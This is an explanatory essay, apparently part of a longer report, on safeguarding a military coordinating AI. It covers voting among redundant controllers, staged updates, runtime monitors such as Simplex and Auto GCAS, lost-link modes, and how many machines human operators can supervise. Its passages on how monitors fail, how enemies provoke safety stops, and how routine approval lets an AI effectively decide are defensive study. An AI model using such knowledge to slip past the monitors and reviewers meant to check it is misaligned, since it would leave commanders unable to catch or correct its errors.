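A cell can protect itself against a broken computer by running several copies of its controller and acting on the majority's answer. If a broken copy gives everyone the same wrong answer, three copies are enough, because the two good ones outvote it. A copy that tells different things to different listeners is harder to deal with. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle about generals of the Byzantine army who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that a group needs at least

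3*f* + 1

participants to withstand *f* that send conflicting messages.

With *f* = 1, the formula requires four computers. To see why three are too few, suppose computer A sends an order to computers B and C. All the working computers must do the same thing, and if A is working, they must do what A ordered. Now suppose A is broken and sends "engage" to B and "hold" to C. B and C then send each other the order they received. B has "engage" from A and a report from C that A said "hold". B would have received the same messages if A were working and C were broken, and in that case it would have to engage, so it engages. By the same reasoning C holds, and the two working computers disagree.

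A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what order they received from A. If A is broken and tells B and C to engage but D to hold, each of the three has two reports of "engage" and one of "hold", so all three engage. If A is working and D is broken, B and C each receive the true order from A and from each other and a false report from D, so they follow the true order by majority.

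Protection against two broken computers takes seven participants, and protection against three takes ten. The number of messages grows faster, from nine for four participants to 156 for seven in the three researchers' method. Unforgeable signatures make the task easier, because C could show B the signed order to hold and so prove that A had sent both orders. Three participants can then withstand one broken computer. The results also assume that a computer can tell when a message is missing, which is difficult if an enemy is jamming the links.

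Voting of this kind ensures that the working computers agree, but not that their answer is correct. Four copies of one model that see the same flock of birds may all identify it as a missile. None of them is broken in the theorem's sense, and because they all agree, voting does not catch the error.

Suppose the system issues a million orders a day, a hardware fault spoils one order in 100,000 on each copy, and the model gets one in a million wrong. A single copy then gives ten wrong orders a day from hardware faults and one from the model. With four copies whose hardware fails independently, faults spoil the same order on two or more copies only about once in four and a half years, but the model still gives one wrong order a day because all four copies run it.

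Using different models in the four copies would catch some of these errors, though studies of language models suggest that it would miss many. Two models that are working properly can also disagree about an ambiguous track, and even copies of one AI agent may answer differently from run to run, so a dissenting vote is no longer good evidence that a computer is broken.

### Staged updates and rollback

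Cells let engineers try new software in one place before they install it everywhere. In the invented country they might update one region, then five, then fifteen, and then the rest. If each of these three trial stages has an independent 90 percent chance of revealing a defect, the chance that a defect gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so one defect in a thousand reaches the whole fleet. A defect that shows itself in the first stage affects at most 200 machines.

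Each stage's 90 percent chance of revealing a defect depends mostly on how long the stage runs. If a defect appears on average once in 1,000 machine-days, a first stage of one region with 200 machines has to run the new software for eleven or twelve days to reach that chance. The next stage, with five regions, needs a little over two days, and the last, with fifteen, needs about 18 hours, so the whole process takes about two weeks. Cutting the first stage to one day would reduce its chance of revealing the defect from 90 percent to 18 percent.

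Waiting longer at each stage doesn't help find a defect that appears only in combat. If a region never follows more than 200 tracks at once in peacetime and the new software fails at 500, the software will pass all three stages, because each one tests it under peacetime conditions. If one defect in twenty is of this kind, about 51 defects in a thousand reach the whole fleet instead of one, and nearly all of them appear only in combat.

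Telephone engineers faced a milder form of this problem. Adams quotes a letter to Congress in which designers at AT&T's Bell Labs admitted that new equipment rarely performs reliably when it first joins the network, even after rigorous tests. He also points out that nobody finds an error in code that never runs.

One partial remedy is to run the combat code during each stage. The Eastport Study Group recommended what it called in-line testing, in which engineers feed simulated data to deployed equipment and simulate the effects of its weapons. A mock attack with 500 tracks in the first region would reveal the defect above before it reached the other 49 regions. Like any simulation, it would miss a defect that depends on a tactic nobody thought to include.

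When a new version fails, operators can roll back to the previous one. Each machine must therefore keep a complete copy of the old software, which must be able to read any data the new version has changed. The mechanism that makes the switch must also keep working when the new software crashes. In the CrowdStrike outage, the mechanism that should have corrected the fault stopped working on many computers. Even with a good mechanism, a rollback that takes five minutes is too slow if a missile will arrive in two minutes.

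A country could prepare for a software defect that appears only in combat by keeping half of its regions one version behind. If the new version had such a defect, 5,000 machines would stop instead of 10,000, and the rest would already be running the older software when the attack began. However, those regions would wait longer for the new version's corrections, and the two versions would have to work together. The arrangement also wouldn't help if both versions had the defect, which is possible because a defect that only combat reveals may have been in the software for years.

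## Limits and safe states on each machine

Rolling back a bad update takes minutes, but an order the AI has already sent may do harm in seconds. The last protection therefore has to be on the machine itself and work whatever has gone wrong in the coordinating AI. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately built checker that blocks or replaces any order that breaks a fixed limit. It helps only if the machine has something safe to do instead, which is easy to arrange for a truck and much harder for an air defence battery under attack.

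### How a monitor takes over

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. A complex controller proposes each action. Engineers don't have to prove that this controller is safe, and according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it can be a neural network or even a human pilot. A decision module checks each proposed action against a limit. If the action fails, the module switches to a backup controller, which performs less well but is simple enough to test exhaustively.

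Suppose the AI sends a truck along a road towards a collapsed bridge. A monitor that waited until the truck reached the edge would be useless, because the truck needs room to brake. In the terms of *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The module has to switch while the truck is still in a recoverable state, with a margin for how far it can travel between two checks. If the truck's speed is *v*, its braking deceleration *a*, the time between checks *t* and the possible error in its position *e*, the backup must take over at a distance of

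*v*<sup>2</sup> / (2*a*) + *vt* + *e*

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. It can travel another 10 metres between half-second checks, and its measured position may be off by 5 metres, so the backup brakes when the vehicle is 65 metres from the limit, even if the AI orders it to keep going. At greater distances, the backup passes the AI's orders through unchanged.

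The backup's assumptions can be wrong. On an icy road that halves the braking, the truck needs 115 metres to stop, so the monitor acts 50 metres too late. If engineers assume ice all year, the monitor stops trucks 50 metres earlier than necessary on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for switching rules in general: rules calculated in advance are quick to check, but they depend on an accurate model and can become over-cautious.

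The module also has to decide when to hand control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable again first. For the truck, that could mean standing still and having a route that avoids the bridge.

Sometimes the only good backup controller is too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. The system accepts a new action only if a safe escape plan would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last escape plan it checked. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 fighters and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision. The guarantee holds only if the model of how the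 aircraft move is correct.

Simplex protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection is lost if the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the backup. A monitor that shares a processor and power supply with the software it checks is therefore weak.

### A monitor that overrules pilots

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in fighter jets since 2014. F-16 pilots sometimes black out in hard turns or lose their sense of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system takes control at the last moment, pulls the aircraft up and gives control back to the pilot.

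*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog, the project's NASA manager, describes how the system keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. The computer reads the aircraft's position and motion, scans a stored map of the terrain ahead, and keeps only the highest point at each distance. It then predicts the path of a recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull of five times the force of gravity and a climb. It allows for errors in each estimate. The system does nothing as long as that path clears the ground, and the autopilot flies the recovery at the last instant it would still work.

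Earlier systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious. The F-16 had six of these systems at various times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The warnings often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate did not change.

The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that "no harm" means, among other things, that a recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. Preventing collisions comes last because the system can't prevent any if pilots turn it off.

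The developers of an Air Force collision avoidance system tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) calls the result a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery stops feeling premature and when even the hardest pull would only just clear the ground. The system has to act within that time.

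Earlier systems used height above the ground, but time to impact works better because an aircraft 1,000 metres up has five seconds left if it is falling at 200 metres a second, and 100 seconds if it is descending at 10. Pulling up hard also helps because it lets the system wait longer before acting. Engineers have kept adjusting the predictions and altitude margins since 2010, when the project flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

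Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms increased their trust the most. They also warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much may fly more recklessly. A commander could likewise trust the machines' monitors too much and accept a worse AI because of them.

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, on an undated page that seems to be several years old. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, a figure that comes from comparing the design with past accidents. Neither organisation says how many crashes happened despite the system or how many recoveries were needless, so its success rate in service is unclear. The saves are still good evidence, because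 an unconscious pilot had little other chance of surviving. The Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin to install it on two types of jet.

A civilian version has had a shorter trial. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, report 53 flights in a small aircraft running NASA software that follows the same principle as Simplex. The software activated needlessly only a few times, but the testers found critical deficiencies in it.

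Auto GCAS has an unusually easy limit to enforce because a fighter pilot almost never has a good reason to hit the ground, the ground doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always harmless. A limit on firing missiles is harder to enforce because there may be a good reason to fire, the target may move, and holding fire may do harm.

### What a monitor can check

Some limits on military machines are almost as simple, because a monitor can check them without knowing why the AI gave the order:

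| Limit | What the monitor compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position and a stored boundary | An interceptor drone may not enter the civilian air corridor |
| Time | The clock and an expiry time | A battery's permission to fire ends at six in the morning |
| Speed | Measured speed and a maximum | A vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h in a town |
| Number of engagements | A counter and a maximum | A battery may fire four interceptors before an officer resets the counter |
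| Authorisation | A signed code and a stored key | A drone may not release a weapon without an officer's code |

These checks can fail if their inputs are wrong. If an enemy fakes satellite navigation signals, for example, a drone can cross a boundary while its monitor still shows it well inside. But engineers can write each check in a few lines of code and test it thoroughly.

No simple monitor can check whether the AI has identified a target correctly. Suppose the AI mistakes a medical helicopter for an attack drone. The monitor will allow the shot if the helicopter is in a permitted area at a permitted hour, the battery has fired only one of the four interceptors it is allowed, and an officer who believed the AI has signed the order. The monitor could also require a high confidence score or agreement from a second sensor, but those can be wrong too. It also can't check whether an attack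 is real, or whether a strike would kill too many civilians for its military purpose. It can still limit the damage from a mistake by stopping the battery after four interceptors.

Developers are building similar limits for AI agents, whose output is only text until a program turns it into an action. Richard and colleagues describe tools that check the output at that point and can block an action that lacks a required authorisation. In another design, engineers verify the agent's policy of permitted actions before deployment, so each check during use is only a quick comparison. A third approach, the behavioural contract, sets a minimum probability that the agent will comply. A minimum of 99.9 percent for each order would allow a thousand breaches a day in the invented country, so the contract can't replace a monitor that blocks each breach.

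It is uncertain how well these tools work. The review gives no figures for how many harmful actions they stop or how many good ones they block, and it says the existing tests cover a narrow range of conditions. It also warns that a mission stated in ordinary language is too vague for engineers to prove that a machine will follow it. A monitor can check a machine's actions against "do not fire west of this line" but not against "protect the coast."

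An enforced limit differs from an instruction because a model can misapply an instruction, whereas a shot counter that has reached its limit blocks the next shot whatever the model concludes. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test by the American company Scout AI. A large model received a command and divided the mission among smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones, and one drone blew up an unarmed truck without human intervention in real time. A founder of the company said the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement. Jacobs does not report whether a separate component enforces those rules or the models only receive them as instructions.

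### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because no automatic control stopped its trading software, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) by the SEC, the market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The program that sent Knight's orders to the market ran on eight servers. A technician installed new code on seven and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated this function. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. On August 1, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.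 In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Any of several simple limits could have caught this. Each customer order led to about 19,000 trades on average, but Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, and at a steady rate they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff had to spot the problem on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

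The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which began to run the old function too. A written procedure for disconnecting the program would have served them better than trying to repair it while it was trading.

The Knight Capital case is strong evidence for automatic stops in trading, where a broker that stops for an hour loses some customers. It is weaker evidence for automatic stops in air defence, because a city may be lost during an hour's shutdown.

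### When the link is lost

This difference matters most when a machine loses its link to the coordinating AI. A fail-safe machine stops in a harmless state, while a fail-operational one keeps working, perhaps with reduced ability. An aircraft can't simply stop in the air, so even reaching a safe state takes some skill. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) describes a civilian system that takes over when a pilot stops responding. It picks an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, talks to air traffic control and lands the aircraft.

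Military machines have less obvious choices:

| Machine | Stop | Return | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | Circles until its fuel runs low | Flies home and leaves the coast unwatched | Keeps watching, but nobody sees its pictures until the link is back |
| Interceptor battery | Holds fire and may let a missile through | Drives to its base, which takes hours and leaves a gap | Fires on its own radar data and may hit a friendly aircraft |
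| Armed drone in flight | Circles with a live weapon | Carries the weapon back over its own country | Attacks, and nobody can call it off if the target has changed |

In peacetime, the surveillance drone should go home after a few minutes without contact. One missed patrol does little harm, and a drone that nobody can contact is a danger to other aircraft. But if each of the invented country's 50 regions had 20 such drones, jamming across the country at the start of an attack would send all 1,000 home at once. Under attack, they would do better to keep patrolling and occasionally fly to a place where the link works.

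The right choice for the battery can depend on whether the country is under attack. In the earlier case, the battery should fire if the chance that an object is hostile exceeds 0.2. Suppose one in 1,000 fast objects approaching a city is hostile in peacetime, and nine in ten are hostile during an attack. The battery should then hold fire in peacetime, but holding fire during an attack would be dangerous. Its radar may show the same thing in both cases, and it has lost the link that would have supplied the information to distinguish them.

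An armed drone heading for a ground target should usually not attack after losing its link, even in war, because a strike on the wrong target cannot be undone, whereas a missed chance to strike is seldom final. The drawback is that the enemy can turn back an attack by jamming. An interceptor drone chasing a cruise missile is in a situation closer to the battery's, since people may die within minutes if it turns back.

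One rule can't suit both peace and war, but an officer can change the rule before the link fails. During an alert, she might allow any battery that loses contact in the next six hours to fire only at objects that move like ballistic missiles, which no airliner does. Slow cruise missiles would still get through. A false warning like the one in 1979 could also lead officers to apply the wartime rule across the country, although it would expire after six hours.

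### Degraded modes, rate limits and restarts

Designers can add degraded modes between normal service and a complete stop, so that a machine does less when it has less information. A battery that loses the national picture could take orders from its own region. If it lost contact with the region too, it could fire only at objects heading straight for it, and if its radar failed, it would hold fire. Crews need to practise each mode so that they find any that don't work before a war starts.

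A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If a battery may launch *r* interceptors a minute and an officer needs *m* minutes to step in, a faulty AI can waste at most *rm* interceptors. With a limit of four a minute and three minutes to react, a battery with 40 interceptors would lose at most 12. But if 30 real missiles arrive within two minutes, the same limit allows only eight launches, so at least 22 missiles have no interceptor fired at them. A designer could raise the limit when a second radar confirms the targets, but the protection against mistaken launches would then depend on that radar's accuracy.

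Limits on each machine can also allow a large total loss. If the country has 500 batteries and each may waste 12 interceptors, a shared fault can waste 6,000. Knight similarly had limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm. A national counter would limit the total, but it needs working links to every battery.

Restarting a computer often clears a fault, as it did for the Patriot's timing error, but the machine has to stay safe during the restart. A parked truck can wait as long as necessary. A drone gliding down from 600 metres at five metres a second has two minutes, so a 40-second restart is acceptable. An interceptor in flight has no time to restart. After a nationwide failure, operators should restart one region first, because machines that receive the same input may crash again, and 10,000 machines requesting orders at once could overload the coordinating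 AI. Each machine should discard the orders it held before the failure, since the situation will have changed.

### False stops and provoked stops

A monitor also stops some good orders. LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance activation, which is unnecessary but harmless, from one that creates a new danger. Braking a truck for no reason is usually a nuisance, but it is dangerous if another truck is close behind.

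Suppose the AI in the invented country gives one wrong order a day and the monitors catch half of such orders. If they also block one good order in 100,000, they make ten false stops a day, or 20 for every wrong order they catch. The monitors are worth having only if a wrong order does more than 20 times as much harm as a false stop. That is clearly true for a patrol drone that might fly into an airliner's path. For a battery under attack, the two harms may be about equal, because a false stop can let a missile through. The battery's limits should therefore be few and well tested. Operators who see 20 false stops for each correct one may also switch the monitors off, as F-16 pilots did with their warning systems.

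An enemy who knows that a battery stops firing after a fixed number of shots, or that drones go home when they lose contact, has a reason to trigger those responses with decoys or jamming. The safety rule then takes the machines out of action at little cost to the enemy, who doesn't have to destroy any of them. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to attacks on a drone's computer. When the attack disrupts the complex controller, the simple one keeps the drone in the air. The attack still limits what the drone can do, but much less than a crash or landing would.

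The same approach suits other machines. A limit is harder for an enemy to exploit if it moves a battery into a degraded mode instead of stopping it from firing, and if an officer at the site can reset it without waiting for a distant headquarters. Keeping the exact limits secret helps for a while, but an enemy can learn them by watching how the machines react to small provocations. Commanders can measure the remaining weakness in exercises by jamming their own links and counting how many machines leave their assigned positions.

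## Human supervision of thousands of machines

A runtime monitor can stop a battery from firing into a civilian air corridor, but it can't recognise a medical helicopter that the AI has mistaken for an attack drone. Armed forces rely on people to catch mistakes like that. In June 2026 the Pentagon assured Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The protection this gives depends on how many decisions each person must review and how long they have for each.

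People can supervise the AI by approving each order before it takes effect, by watching it act and stopping it if something goes wrong, or by setting limits in advance and letting it act on its own within them. A force can combine these methods, for example by approving every shot, watching the patrols and setting a speed limit for the trucks.

### Approving every order

Suppose a reviewer in the invented country takes ten seconds to read and approve an order. Reviewing a million orders a day would take about 2,800 hours, so 347 people would each have to work eight hours without a pause, with about 116 of them on duty at any moment. A country with 10,000 military machines could probably find 347 reviewers.

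During an attack, the 116 reviewers could not keep up with the AI's orders. If it issued 6,000 in one minute, they would need more than eight minutes to review them all, which is too long for a battery that has 90 seconds to launch.

Ten seconds is also too short to learn much about a track. If a reviewer's screen shows only the AI's fused picture, she has no new information and will tend to repeat the AI's mistake. Even good information from several sources can mislead. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and the gunners may well have been looking at the same figures,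 in which case the second report added little to the first.

The country could save effort by having people review only the orders that can't be undone. If 10,000 of the million daily orders are to fire or hold fire, 21 people could spend a full minute on each. On a quiet day, this is a better use of reviewers than spending ten seconds on every order. During an attack, though, most of the urgent orders are irreversible, and they arrive at the same time.

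### How many machines one person can watch

An operator who watches machines, and doesn't approve their orders, can leave each one alone for a while. Its neglect time is how long it works acceptably without attention. The interaction time is how long she then needs to put it right. While one machine runs unattended, she can help as many others as the interaction time fits into the neglect time. Counting the unattended machine too gives the fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle:

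machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, one operator can supervise 21 machines (the fan-out). The invented country would need about 476 operators at any one time, or roughly 1,430 across three eight-hour shifts. This is four times as many people as it would need to approve every order, because operators would give each machine about 69 minutes of attention a day, while approving its 100 daily orders at ten seconds each would take only 17 minutes.

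The formula gives an upper limit, because an operator with 21 such machines is busy every second. If two of them need her at once, one has to wait. She also has to see an action to stop it. If she looks at each machine for 30 seconds in turn, and no alarm draws her attention, she has about one chance in nine of looking at a battery at some point during its interceptor's 40-second flight.

Strasiser, who speaks for the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, promises that the software will "cut operator workload", according to Newsroom America. The announcement doesn't include a number of vehicles per operator. A buyer could ask for the neglect time and the interaction time, measured in bad conditions as well as good ones, because the fan-out changes quickly with both:

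| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Machines per operator | Operators for 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrols | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 | 476 |
| Storms and some jamming | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 | 1,667 |
| Large attack | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 | 5,000 |

The times are invented, but it is realistic that machines get into trouble sooner during an attack and that operators need longer to understand what has happened. A country that hired 476 operators for quiet patrols would have less than a tenth of the people it needed in an attack.

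### When every machine needs help at once

The formula also assumes that machines need help at different times, which is false when they share a fault. Suppose a bad satellite time signal stops all 21 of an operator's machines at once. The last one waits ten minutes if she needs 30 seconds for each, or an hour if the problem is new to her and each takes three minutes.

The US Navy had a small version of this problem when its drone boats stalled at the same time off California. A trial in which machines fail one at a time would not reveal this problem.

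Adding operators shortens the wait only gradually. To make sure that no machine waits, the country would need one operator per machine, which defeats the purpose of the AI. It is better to let the operator give one instruction, such as "hold position", to all 21 machines. That shortens the wait to seconds, but if she has misunderstood the problem, her mistake affects all 21. The wait is less dangerous for machines that can stop safely by themselves, but a battery under attack cannot.

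### What automation does to the people who watch it

The numbers so far are for operators who are always alert. Richard and colleagues' review of AI agents in command and control summarises several decades of research on how people supervise automation. An operator needs to know what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it performs badly, and needs the authority and time to step in. People supervise less well when they monitor several vehicles, robots or software agents under time pressure or in cluttered surroundings. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and it often mattered more than experience. If this also holds in air defence, training can't make up for a deadline that is too short.

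Automation usually improves routine performance and often reduces workload. But it makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. People who only monitor a system take in information passively, notice failures later, and have to work out what is going on before they can act, so they have less chance of correcting an error before it does harm.

Reliability has a similar drawback, because as a system gets better at routine work, operators pay less attention to it and are less prepared when it fails. Showing operators what the system is doing tends to improve their awareness and performance, but some displays add mental effort, and the results vary by task. Explanations can increase over-reliance, because a good explanation makes a wrong answer sound plausible. Probasco and colleagues worry that military assistants built on language models, by conversing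 in ordinary language, encourage operators to think of them as human companions.

These findings are consistent enough to take seriously, and they give good reasons to distrust a high fan-out. But Richard and colleagues describe the direction of the effects and not their size, so their review gives no safe number of machines per operator. They also leave open how to test whether people can supervise a given system, because that takes experiments on human operators, which their collection of testing practices doesn't cover.

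### When approval becomes routine

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that keeps reassigning tasks as the state of each unit changes. The number of items each officer has to check depends on the AI's output, not the size of the staff, so officers have the least time for each item when the fighting is heaviest. They approve more recommendations as the system improves, but also as approval becomes a habit. Once they approve nearly everything, the AI is in effect making the decisions. The scenario is hypothetical rather than experimental, but it fits the research on attention.

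A reviewer in the invented country has little to keep her alert. At ten seconds an order, she reads 2,880 orders in a shift. If one order in a million is wrong, she will see a wrong one about once every 347 shifts. If the AI made errors a hundred times as often, she would see one every three or four shifts and have much more reason to read carefully.

The approval rate can't show whether reviewers are reading the orders. If they receive a million orders a day and one is bad, perfect reviewers would reject only one more order a day than reviewers who approved everything unread. Real reviewers also reject good orders by mistake. If they did so once in 1,000 orders, they would block 1,000 good orders a day while looking for the bad one.

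Richard and colleagues recommend counting the orders that operators reject and recording why. The reasons matter more than the count, since a reason like "the pilot answered on the radio" is evidence that the operator checked the order, while "unclear" is not. But these records don't include the wrong orders that operators fail to reject.

Trainers could measure how many errors the reviewers catch by planting wrong orders among the real ones, with a block that keeps the planted orders from reaching any machine. If the reviewers caught all of 300 varied examples, the trainers could say with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100 errors of that kind. Waiting for 300 natural errors would take about ten months, and nobody would know how many others the reviewers had missed. Planting one error per reviewer per shift would add only 347 orders to the daily total of one million.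 Each reviewer would then see a wrong order every day, which might also keep her more attentive.

Testing reviewers with planted errors has weaknesses. Trainers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones. The block that stops planted errors from being carried out must never fail. Trainers would also have to stop planting errors during an attack, when they most need to know how well the reviewers are doing. Exercises can fill part of that gap. For example, a commander could switch off the AI without warning and time how long the staff take to regain control.

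All of this requires somebody to keep collecting data after the system enters service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, officials with questions had few people to ask, because the Pentagon office that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February.

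### The case for supervising only plans and limits

Commanders have never approved every shot. A general gives a battalion an objective, a boundary and rules about when to fire, and the soldiers decide the rest. People could supervise a coordinating AI in the same way, by setting limits on what it may do. If each of the invented country's 50 regions had 20 limits, 25 people working forty hours a week could spend an hour on every limit every week. Spending an hour deciding where a no-fire zone should end is probably more useful than checking thousands of orders for ten seconds each. When a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away, people may be able to supervise the AI only through limits they set before the attack.

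Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of this. Ramos thinks they may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, but he rejects them in close combat on the ground. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that AI computes but does not judge. This argument doesn't establish how often an AI would be wrong, and his own case shows that people misjudge such scenes too. He concedes that an AI that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have helped him in 2009, but he objects to letting it make the decision.

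The distinction between air and ground is useful, but identification in the air is harder than Ramos suggests. In 2003, crewed Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq, in the kind of setting where he expects machines to do well. So neither structured airspace nor a human crew guarantees correct identification.

Limits also let through any wrong order that stays inside them. A mistake in a limit affects every order under it, so people need to work carefully during the hour they spend on each one.

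Approving a plan is difficult in its own way because the officer has to judge a forecast. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few military models of tactics or operations have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. If the AI gives a plan a 90 percent chance of success, the officer may have no way to tell whether that estimate is reliable. Plans also change after approval. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the aim, from control, which adjusts to events. An AI that reorders priorities during a battle takes over control without anyone having decided to give it that role. One remedy is to have approval expire after, say, two hours, or as soon as the AI has moved a tenth of the machines away from the plan.

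Supervising limits may also take more people than the 25 in the example. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, argues that computers have historically created new work for people, such as building interfaces and repairing glitches, rather than simply replacing them. In the invented country, somebody would have to move the boundary when a field hospital moved, retest the monitors and explain the change to 50 regional staffs.

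For patrols and supply runs, supervising plans and limits is probably enough, since operators can usually reverse a mistake. For shots in peacetime, approving each one takes little effort and is well worth the delay. A large attack is the difficult case, because approving each shot is too slow and limits can't identify the target.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." This doesn't require a person to approve each shot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) defines autonomous weapons to include "operator-supervised" ones, which choose and attack targets without further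 input but which an operator can override.

The directive contains several of the safeguards discussed above. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, and the operator must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the policy section doesn't limit how many weapons one operator may supervise or set a minimum time for a decision, so an official could approve a fan-out of 21 or 2,100 as "appropriate".

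Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon waives this review for some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend occupied bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects, not people. The exception is reasonable because people may be too slow to respond to such attacks. But during a massed attack, an operator must also attend to all her machines at once, so the Pentagon requires less senior review when supervision is weakest.

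It is uncertain how the directive would apply to a coordinating AI. The exception covers "local defense", which hardly describes defending 50 regions, although it allows networks whose weapons are far from the base they protect. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, and a developer might argue that software that only sends orders to weapons is not itself a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, an AI that directed interceptors would clearly fall under the rules.

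On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. President Trump also told the department to adopt AI that respects the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended using it to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with other kinds. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so the directive's 2023 text remains the best public guide.

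Military doctrine has moved towards less supervision. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved unpublished guidance on choosing targets, which Bloomberg obtained. According to NDTV, the guidance says that people initiate actions in current systems, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter containing these statements is about the future and doesn't authorise any weapon. It is still hard to reconcile with the assurance that a human is always in the loop, because in the usual military terms monitoring doesn't count as being in the loop.

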